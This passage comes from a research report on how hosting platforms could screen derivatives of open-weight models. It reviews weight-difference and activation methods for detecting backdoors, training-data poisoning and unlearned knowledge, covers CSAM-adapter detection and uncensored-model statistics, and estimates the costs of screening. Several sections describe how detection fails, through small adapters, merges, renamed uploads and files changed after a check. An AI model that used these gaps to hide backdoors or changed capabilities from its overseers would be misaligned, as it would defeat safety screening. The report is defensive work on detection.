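The quickest way to reduce testing is to test one model on behalf of all its compressed copies. Of the 11,598 models that UFinder flagged, 8,647 were compressed versions of other models (bottom of the table), so this would leave about 3,000 to consider. A host would first need to confirm that each copy matches its stated source model. Otherwise, someone could hide a retrained model behind a label such as "4-bit version".

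Family trees are also useful after a test. If a derivative turns out to be dangerous, the host can use the tree to find its compressed copies, fine-tunes and any merges that include it, and check those next.

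## Can weights or internal activity reveal a gain without a full test?

Comparing a derivative's weights or internal activity with its parent's can often show what the extra training was about, or that someone planted a hidden behaviour, without asking the model a dangerous question. It rarely shows how much better the derivative has become at a dangerous task. A few methods predict test scores from such comparisons, but only on harmless subjects and in narrow conditions.

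Nearly all of these methods need the parent model, which a host can often find from the family tree. A tester can then compare the model's weights or hidden states with the parent's. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model's layers pass on as it reads a text, and both models must read the same text. Comparing weights requires no prompts, but billions of small changes are hard to interpret. Comparing hidden states shows what the changes do, but only for the texts that the tester tries.

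### The main directions of a change

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) introduced WeightWatch, which uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest patterns in the weight difference. This calculation splits a table of numbers into simple patterns and ranks them by strength. Each pattern has an input direction, which determines when the change takes effect, and an output direction, which is what the change adds.

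Suppose the weight difference for one layer is a table with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). The input (1, 0) produces an extra output of (4, 2), and the input (0, 1) produces (2, 1), which points in the same direction. The input (1, −2) produces (0, 0), so fine-tuning doesn't change the layer's output for that input. Fine-tuning has therefore only added some multiple of (2, 1) to this layer's output. Real tables contain thousands of such directions, and WeightWatch keeps the top 20 output directions from each of two tables in every layer.

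The tester then runs ordinary conversations through the derivative and records how closely its hidden states line up with each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. If ordinary text always scores between −0.1 and 0.2 on one direction and a new text scores 0.6, WeightWatch flags the new text.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models with a backdoor, which made them answer harmful requests only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered replies, with false positives below 1%. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary conversations.

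They also tested models that had gone through unlearning, to see whether WeightWatch would flag questions about the suppressed subject.

| What developers had tried to suppress | Replies flagged |
|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 91.0% |
| Hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% |
| Harmful content in general | 95.4% |

The middle row is the most relevant to dangerous capability but has by far the weakest result. Even so, by adjusting the hidden states of the model in that row along the directions, Zhong and Raghunathan restored about 77% of its original performance on the WMDP biology questions and 39% on the hacking questions. A tester could use the same approach to look for knowledge that a derivative has but doesn't show.

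WeightWatch can't flag a behaviour that never occurs in the conversations run through the model. A host looking for virology skill would have to include text about virology, and might not think to include the right text for an unexpected skill. A large and varied collection helps. The team ran a million conversations through three popular chat models and had another AI model summarise the ones that lined up most strongly with each direction. The summaries revealed several surprises, such as directions linked to writing prompts for image generators. They also suggested that Qwen's training had emphasised emojis, and Qwen did use them in 50% of suitable replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

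The same audit shows that a model can be trained on a subject without becoming good at it. Maths made up about 5% to 8% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples, yet OLMo solved only 8.5% of the GSM8K word problems, while a Llama model of similar size solved 80.6%. Only 1.5% of OLMo's directions concerned maths, compared with 5.3% of Llama's, so the number of directions might indicate skill, though three models are too few to tell.

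### Harmful training data in the hidden states

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which someone has mixed a small share of harmful examples into otherwise ordinary training data. It runs 10 to 30 prompts on the relevant subject through the parent and the derivative, then compares their hidden states at a middle layer, so neither model has to write an answer.

Much of the difference between two models is in style, such as formatting and punctuation. To filter this out, CANARY uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent hidden states as a short list of active features. CANARY drops the features that mainly reflect style, rebuilds the difference from the rest, and sums the squares of its values. As a simplified example, suppose fine-tuning changed a formatting feature by 4 and two content features by 2 and 1. The full score would be 16 + 4 + 1 = 21,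 but dropping the formatting feature lowers it to 5. A score well above that of a clean fine-tune is a warning.

Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice, some of it harmful. CANARY separated the contaminated models from clean ones perfectly (an AUROC of 1.000) even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. A method that checked the models' written answers for harm found nothing until 7.5% of the examples were harmful. CANARY also didn't flag harmless changes, as its AUROC was about 0.5, the same as guessing, when the added examples taught a legal persona or consisted of random tokens.

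The paper's summary reports the 1% result for four model designs, but the detailed results at 1% cover only Qwen. Parekh compared the other designs at 5% or 10%. SmolLM2-1.7B did worst, with an AUROC of about 0.82, because the scores for its clean fine-tunes were much noisier.

Small LoRA adapters were also harder to detect, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.86 on the Qwen model. Parekh argues that this doesn't help an attacker much, since an adapter too small to detect easily is also too small to do lasting harm. That argument is less reassuring for skills, because in David and Gervais's experiment a LoRA adapter was enough to make a small model much better at security tasks.

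A host would struggle to use CANARY on arbitrary uploads, because the test relied on clean fine-tunes made with the same settings and on the same subject, which a host would rarely have. The largest model tested had about 2 billion weights, and Parekh calls testing on models with 70 billion or more the most important open problem.

The experiment also didn't test a gain in dangerous capability, because a model that learns to give bad medical advice hasn't gained a skill. Parekh didn't test training that teaches accurate virology, and a derivative trained that way might have a high or low CANARY score.

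### Screening image adapters without making images

Some of the most practical work comes from child protection. People make LoRA adapters that specialise image generators to produce child sexual abuse material, and a host can't lawfully test a suspicious adapter by generating images.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) worked with the child-safety organisation Thorn to develop Gaussian probing, which they describe in *Evaluation without Generation*. The method tests adapters for image generators that gradually turn random noise into a picture. It loads an adapter into its parent model, feeds in random noise without a prompt, and records the hidden states at each step. It averages these over many noise samples and never produces a viewable image. A simple classifier, trained on adapters whose type is already known, then predicts what the new adapter is for.

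The classifier identified every illegal adapter, but there were few of them. Authorised organisations held these adapters throughout. The last column below is calculated with the same 3/*n* rule as for UFinder's checks, on the assumption that the adapters were a random sample.

| Image model | Abuse adapters, all detected | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged | Miss rate could still be as high as |
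|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | under 1% | 17% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | under 1% | 9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4.2% | 4% |

"Ordinary" here means adapters without sexual content. The classifier also flagged about 2% to 4% of adult-content adapters, but some of those flags may have been correct, since the adapters' exact training data was unknown.

Suriyakumar and colleagues compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that used the adapters' weights directly as input. On adapters from the sharing site CivitAI, the two methods were about equally good at separating adult content from ordinary content, with AUROCs of 0.924 for Gaussian probing and 0.920 for the weight classifier. But makers of adult adapters tended to use settings that produce larger weight changes, and the weight classifier partly relied on this difference in size. When the team scaled every adapter's changes to the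 same size, the weight classifier's AUROC fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose to 0.943. Gaussian probing was more robust to this change because it measures an adapter's effect on the model's internal activity, which depends less on the training settings.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The weight-reading classifier could often tell apart adapters trained on two harmless image collections, so it was recognising particular datasets as well as their content. On two of the three image models, Gaussian probing could barely tell these adapters apart, but it still separated adult from ordinary content.

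In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute read weights without relying on their size. They took only the strongest output direction from each layer, which is much like the first of WeightWatch's 20 directions. Multiplying the table in the earlier example by ten would leave its direction, (2, 1), unchanged. The calculation doesn't run the image model, so it works on an ordinary computer.

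The team trained and tested its classifiers only on harmless stand-ins, such as the apparent age of people in the training pictures. The scores below are AUROCs.

| What the classifier had to identify | Strongest directions | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent age | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Animal genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven broad subjects | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Combining the two methods raised the score on the seven subjects to at least 0.993, so each seems to detect something the other misses. The age classifier also gave no confident answers on 627 adapters unrelated to people's ages, which is important for a tool that would mostly check harmless uploads.

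Using directions doesn't completely avoid the problem of recognising datasets. A classifier scored 0.957 at recognising birds when it learned from two photo collections together, but 0.77 or 0.85 when it learned from one and was tested on the other. A virology detector trained on adapters from one set of papers could similarly do worse on adapters from another.

### Language models that read weights

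In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks were for from their raw weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, tested whether this would help with safety checks. They gave Astra the weights of two models or adapters as plain text, told it that one was bad, and asked which. Astra couldn't run code.

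| What Astra had to pick out | Correct |
|---|---|
| A small language model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A small language model poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that made a model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor, at two levels of reasoning effort | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 |

Guessing would be right half the time. It would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time, but at least 23 out of 32 only about 1% of the time. The third result is therefore fairly good evidence that Astra did better than guessing, although all 32 trials reused the same four adapters.

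Astra never found a trigger or correctly described what a bad model did. In the first test, it detected that some very rare tokens had unusually well-trained weights, a side effect of the poisoning. In the second, it usually concluded that the model had learned to stop writing early, when the model actually wrote gibberish in response to a trigger. The second test is closer to what a host faces, because a fine-tuned model differs from its parent by small changes spread across all the weights.

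The networks were tiny by current standards. The language models had 190 million weights, and the adapters were for a model with 800 million. Goworek and colleagues did the work in a three-day sprint and suggest that access to programming tools could improve the results. But their tests on game-playing networks show a similar limit. Astra could usually identify where things were on the board but mostly missed what the actions did.

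Other researchers are training models specially for this job. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes one method that trains a language model to diagnose backdoors in small networks, and another that trains a model to describe its own fine-tuning changes in words. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes a task in which the agent uses only a model's weight difference to work out what concept the model learned. A correct description would help a host choose which models to test.

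### Predicting a test score

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to inferring ability directly from weights. It works on LoRA adapters, which store a change to a model's weights as two thin matrices, B and A. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product BA the same, so two adapters that make the same change can contain completely different numbers. W2T therefore uses singular value decomposition to convert each adapter to a standard form, and a neural network then predicts a score from that form.

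The team trained many adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, using different training settings. For adapters W2T hadn't seen, its predictions of ARC-Easy accuracy were off by an average of 0.32 percentage points and had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual scores.

This result is impressive, but it comes from an easy version of the problem. Every adapter had the same parent model and was trained on the same task, so W2T only had to estimate how well the training had gone. Doing the same for virology would require a large collection of virology adapters with known scores, which would be hazardous to make. W2T was also much worse at identifying what a language adapter's training data contained, with an AUROC of only 0.61 for the emotions expressed in the training texts. Han and colleagues didn't cover merged adapters, and they warn against treating such tools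 as definitive judgements of a model's capability or safety.

Hidden states can also predict what a model knows. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces a probe called KEEN, which estimates how many common questions a model can answer about a person, place or other named subject. The model reads only the name, in a neutral sentence. KEEN takes the hidden states from layers about three quarters of the way through the model, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

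Across six models, KEEN's score correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7 with the model's real accuracy on each subject. In the experiment most relevant to derivatives, Gottesman and Geva trained a probe on a parent model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, then fine-tuned the parent on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. Accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 on average, and the unchanged probe's score rose by 0.18. The probe therefore detected the gain in knowledge and its approximate size without the model having to answer any questions.

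KEEN sometimes also detected knowledge that no longer showed in the model's answers. For 85 other subjects, fine-tuning cut accuracy from 0.50 to 0.24, but the probe's score stayed almost the same. When Gottesman and Geva bypassed the later layers, accuracy returned almost to its original level, which showed that the knowledge was still there. This is useful when testing for underlying capability, because a derivative that refuses to answer or doesn't reveal its knowledge might still get a high score.

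But a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in accuracy unexplained, so KEEN would be better for initial screening than for a final judgement. Another limitation is that it measures knowledge of facts about named things. A derivative could answer many factual questions about a virus yet be unable to explain why an experiment failed, and KEEN has no obvious way to score that kind of troubleshooting.

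A fine-tuner can predict a model's score even earlier. *TuneAhead* (2026) describes a method that does this using features of the training data and the first stage of training. In a test on more than 1,300 fine-tuned models, about three quarters of its predictions for TruthfulQA were within three percentage points of the actual score. A host that receives only the finished weights lacks the information this method needs.

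### Why a change of subject isn't a gain in ability

Most of these methods identify what a model was trained to do. That is enough for abuse material, where the specialisation is itself the problem. For biology or hacking, a host needs to know how much help the model can give, which can be little even if it was trained for the subject and substantial even if it wasn't.

A detector could easily flag a very small model trained on virology even if it had learned little, and could miss a dangerous gain from harmless-looking training. Even a perfect detector would probably have reported ordinary chemistry for the models that Kaunismaa and colleagues trained, and it might have reported mainly coding and reasoning for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

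The size of the weight change is also a poor guide to capability gains. Training on a single example often unlocked Greenblatt and colleagues' coding models, but it probably changed the weights far less than training on thousands of examples of a new writing style would.

Methods that look only at the strongest direction can miss a skill in a merged model. Suppose one source's main change has a strength of 2 and another's has a strength of 3, and the two point in unrelated directions. An equal merge halves them to 1 and 1.5, so the strongest direction comes entirely from the second source, even if the first source's skill survives. Africa and colleagues show this mathematically and note that a tester can't use directions to certify what a combined model can generate. Keeping more directions, as WeightWatch does, would help, but a tester would still have to find out whether the skills work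 together.

Weights may be more useful for showing that a derivative has probably *not* gained a capability. Simple refusal ablation removes one direction from the model's output, so the weight difference should contain a single strong pattern in each table the edit touched and nothing elsewhere. If a host finds only that, the copy is very unlikely to have learned virology, and results from good tests of the parent with its refusals removed should still apply. Any other substantial change would suggest further training or merging. This follows from how the edit works, but none of the studies above tested it as a screen. Compression would also blur the pattern by slightly changing every weight.

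To test whether any of these methods can detect a gain in ability, researchers would need derivatives whose gains they had already measured. They could use medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, as Rathi and Radford did, and make uncensored copies, fine-tunes, merges and distilled models from several parents. They would measure how much each one improved on its parent with refusals removed, then check how well each method predicted that improvement for parents and datasets not used to develop the method. A method should give a score close to zero to an uncensored copy, and to a small model that was trained on a lot of medical text but learned little. If it gave either one a high score, it would be detecting the change in behaviour or training rather than a gain in ability.

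## What would screening by hosting platforms catch in practice?

Hosting platforms now catch some malware and a few models that their makers openly advertise for crime. They would probably miss a derivative that had become much better at virology, because no large host appears to test uploads for dangerous capability. A host with accurate tests could find most of the dangerous models uploaded to it. It would also flag many harmless ones, and copies of the dangerous ones could survive elsewhere.

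### What hosts check now

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file in a repository each time someone changes it. It warns visitors about any file that looks unsafe and advises the owner to delete it. Cisco agreed to provide the scanner, and the site also shows results from other security services, including VirusTotal (2025). All these tools look for code that could attack a downloader's computer. A model that gives excellent advice on growing biological viruses would pass, because its files contain no such code.

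Some malware also gets through screening. In November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories. Five contained malicious files, with 2,428 downloads between them, and all five were still online. Two had a Windows trojan stored after the end of the model's weights, where programs that run models never read data. The maker had compressed one of the trojans, which hid it from antivirus software. At least four of the five repositories had "uncensored" or a similar word in their names, so the intended victims seem to have been people looking for uncensored models.

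Anyone can report a repository to Hugging Face. The form offers four reasons (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other), and Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a report opens a public discussion. This is awkward for a dangerous model, because anyone can see from the discussion where to find it. Staff also act on private reports. In *Illegal or restricted content*, for example, a staff member, no-mad, flagged an application after a private report and offered to restore it once the owner had fixed the problem.

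CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Ollama runs a registry that lets people install a language model with one command. There seems to be no public account of either company testing whether uploaded models can help with weapons or hacking.

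### Where Hugging Face draws the line

Hugging Face's content policy covers some dangerous models. It bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. It also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove the content and suspend the uploader's account, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

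The word "designed" makes this rule hard to apply to derivatives. An uncensored general-purpose model may write malware on request even if its maker never intended it to. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive hacking. But Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found several similar models still online a month later, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

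Judging a model by its advertising takes little effort and is reasonable when the maker openly invites crime. But the maker can easily avoid this screening by uploading the same weights under a blander name. The maker of the GLM-5.3 version still advertised an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro. The original K3.1 Pro solved 81% of Moonshot's hacking tasks, so if the edit preserved that ability, the unrestricted version could be at least as useful to an attacker as the model Hugging Face removed.

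Hugging Face can already act on a model's dangerous abilities under a clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, that lets it moderate other types of content as machine learning advances. The clause gives no criteria, so a fine-tuner can't tell in advance what would count as too dangerous. GitHub is a little more specific in its rules on AI tools for making abuse images and terrorist propaganda. It tells users that it considers a project's context, including how the project is configured and marketed. A host could add a model's measured abilities to these factors.

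Hosting platforms may fail to enforce even clear rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models explicitly made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, which Hugging Face's policy forbids. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a European watchdog found that seven of nine top image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and that only 3% had any moderation. The European Commission said it was examining the findings, according to Brandstätter (2026) in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*. A gain in virology skill is far harder to detect than these violations, which anyone can recognise from a file name or a single picture.

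### Counting uncensored models and their copies

Counts of uncensored models on Hugging Face range from about 6,000 to 12,000, depending on the definition. Stokel-Walker gives more than 6,500 for July 2026, based on three tags that makers use. An NPR report from May, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, similarly found over 6,000 models with refusals removed by weight editing, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* drew on 8,608 repositories in 2025, using a broader definition that included other ways of modifying a model's safety training.

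The most detailed survey is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, from the AI security company 10a Labs (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and used an AI model to sort the results. They found 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the totals are approximate.

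Output rose after November 2025, when new software reduced the work of removing refusals to a single command. Makers published about 338 originals a month over the next four and a half months, up from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months. The number of makers also grew, from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

Copying uncensored models is much more concentrated than making them. While 61% of makers had published only one uncensored model, three accounts had produced 52% of all the compressed copies. These three accounts mostly convert other people's models into formats that run on ordinary computers, and at least one takes requests from the public. Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, so deleting that maker's account would leave most of the files online.

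None of these figures is a count of dangerous models. About 41% of the repositories in the 10a Labs survey hold models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which are usually much weaker than the leading open models. Removing all 12,000 repositories would therefore delete thousands of models with little dangerous ability.

### Ten dangerous models among 100,000

Suppose people upload 100,000 models, about 40 days' worth at the summer's rate, and ten of them have crossed a danger threshold. The host runs a quick screen that catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Everything flagged goes on to a thorough test, which catches 80% of the dangerous models it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average, the numbers would be:

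| Stage | Harmless models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | 99,990 | 10 |
| Flagged by the screen | about 2,000 | 9.5 |
| Flagged again by the thorough test | about 20 | 7.6 |

Harmless uploads are so much more common than dangerous ones that only about one in 210 of the models the screen flags is dangerous, even though the screen looks accurate. Even after the second test, nearly three quarters of the remaining models are harmless.

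If the thorough test costs $10,000 per model, the host spends about $20 million on this batch, or $2.6 million for each dangerous model it finds. Testing all 100,000 would cost $1 billion. Reducing false alarms is the cheapest improvement. If the false-positive rate were 0.5% instead of 2%, the screen would flag about 510 models and testing them would cost roughly $5 million. That would be worth considering even if the screen then caught only 90% of dangerous models, since the host would find 7.2 of them on average instead of 7.6. Whether saving $15 million justifies missing 0.4 more dangerous models on average depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do.

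The host also has to decide when to block a model. If it blocked everything the screen flagged, it would wrongly block about 50 models a day. If it waited for the second test, it would wrongly block about one every two days, few enough for specialists to review each case, but people could download a dangerous model while the test was running. A host could limit this risk by delaying publication only for the models at the top of its priority list.

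Appeals would be difficult even at one case every two days. A maker would want to know which answers counted against the model, but the host couldn't reveal them without giving away secret questions and perhaps hazardous information. The host could instead repeat the thorough test with new questions. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, the repeat would clear nearly all of the 20 harmless models, but it would also clear one or two of the dangerous ones. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face's policy already lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body under the EU's Digital Services Act. That body would need people who could judge a biology evaluation.

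File scanning shows how many false alarms screening can produce. JFrog (2025) examined Hugging Face models that a scan for unsafe code had marked as dangerous, and judged more than 96% of them to be false positives. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it had a reason to look for its rivals' mistakes. It also found over 28,000 models with a milder "suspicious" label, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. Users who see that many warnings may well start to ignore them.

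The example favours the host by assuming that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on similar exam questions, a model that has memorised the answers could score highly on both, and the second test might wrongly flag 10% of the harmless models it received. That would leave 200 harmless models instead of 20. The error rates are also invented, because nobody has measured how often the weight and activity detectors miss a real gain in dangerous ability. The number of dangerous models is unknown too. If there were one in 100,000 instead of ten, the host would end up with about 26 harmless models for every dangerous one.

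Testing each original model and applying the result to its compressed copies would help here too. If the ten dangerous files matched the average in the 10a Labs survey, about three would be originals and seven would be copies, so the host would have only the originals to find. But if it missed one, it would let that model's copies through as well.

### Models and changes a host can't see

Hosts can't screen models that people never upload. Someone can download an ordinary model, fine-tune it on a private computer and share it only with friends. A model that passes every test may also change after download, because users can combine it with adapters, other models or a search tool.

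Uploaders can also change a model after the first check. In one of the malware campaigns Düzgün describes, the attacker uploaded the files and, days later, switched on the instructions that made the model prompt users to run the hidden program. Hugging Face repeats its malware scan at each change, but a $10,000 capability test is too expensive to repeat that often, so a host would have to check whether the weights themselves had changed and rerun the test only if they had.

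Removing a model from one site leaves any copies on other sites. By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one file on Ollama, with 173 downloads. Both files had the same hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which confirmed the match. If hosts shared the hashes of files they had removed, Ollama could have blocked this one automatically. That would stop only exact copies, because changing a single byte or compressing the model again gives the file a new hash. To catch derivatives, hosts would also need to compare weights.

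An announced ban gives people time to make copies. When CivitAI said it would remove models of real people, it gave uploaders a short period before the ban took effect. Users organised on Discord to save the models, and 404 Media found that they had moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. A host that finds a dangerous derivative should therefore remove it first, warn other hosts privately, and explain the decision afterwards.

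It is harder to say how much availability falls when a large source disappears. One of the three accounts that dominate copying, which held 936 compressed copies, vanished from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected the data. Garcia and colleagues write that the models persist as copies elsewhere, but they don't say how many survive or who removed the account. Tracking those 936 files would be a good way to measure how much a takedown reduces availability.

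### Are hosts a good place to check?

The best argument for checking models at hosts is that so many people get their models from so few places. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Nearly all downloads come from a small share of repositories, and three accounts make half of the compressed copies of uncensored models. A host could ask those accounts not to convert any model that had failed a test. Banning them would be much cruder, because one of the three has converted more than 26,000 models, and the survey counted only 364 of its conversions as uncensored.

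Convenience also seems to affect how many people use these models. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, at about the time Ollama's registry matured and months before the jump in new uncensored models. The timing doesn't prove that Ollama caused the growth, but it suggests that making a model harder to install could reduce its use, even if determined people could still get it. Alan Woodward, a security expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, similarly distinguishes between criminals removing safeguards themselves and someone distributing the resulting models to everyone. Wide distribution matters most for novices, the people OpenAI's High level is about.

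Displacement is a serious but not decisive objection to screening, because some users won't follow a model to an obscure site. When others do, the host loses the chance to see what they upload next. The developer of the software that automated refusal removal told NPR he was working to keep it available in case hosts took such models down. If people can remove refusals at home in minutes, deleting uncensored copies achieves little while the parent stays online. Removing a derivative with rare added skills would achieve more, because few people could recreate it.

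Screening would hinder some legitimate research. Security professionals use uncensored models to investigate software flaws, and law enforcement may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Critics such as Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, think the benefits don't outweigh the risks, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make refusal ablation possible, wants something between models that developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions.

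Restricted access could be that middle course for a derivative that fails a capability test. Hugging Face already lets makers require users to accept conditions before opening a model's files, and one of the remaining GLM-5.3 derivatives is restricted this way. Clicking "accept" won't stop a criminal, so the host would have to check who was asking and why, which is practical for a few dozen models but not for 12,000. Any approved user could still leak the weights.

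### What misuse reports add

Reports of misuse can show what people try to do with a model, which platforms can't learn from its weights and model card. Lin and colleagues began their work on UFinder because criminals were increasingly running malicious services on uncensored models. NPR describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model, and someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications in its survey, or 25%, as explicitly malicious.

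These cases are much better evidence of demand than of new ability. Garcia and colleagues found that the hacking applications were conventional programs built on existing models, with instructions and tools supplying the malicious part. A host that screened the underlying model would see an ordinary uncensored model. The chat-room claim doesn't show whether the answers were right, or whether a search engine would have given the same ones. Most misuse also leaves no record that a host could see, because people run the models on their own computers.

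Reports could still make screening much more efficient. Suppose a host receives 100 credible reports and ten of them concern models that have crossed a threshold. With the same thorough test as before, it would flag eight dangerous models and about one harmless model, for $1 million instead of $20 million. To be credible, a report would need to identify the exact file, describe a task that the model completed, and ideally show that the parent model failed at the same task even with its refusals removed. Hugging Face doesn't ask for any of this on its form. A private channel for such reports would cost little. For biological weapons, though, a host would need to act before there was evidence of actual misuse.
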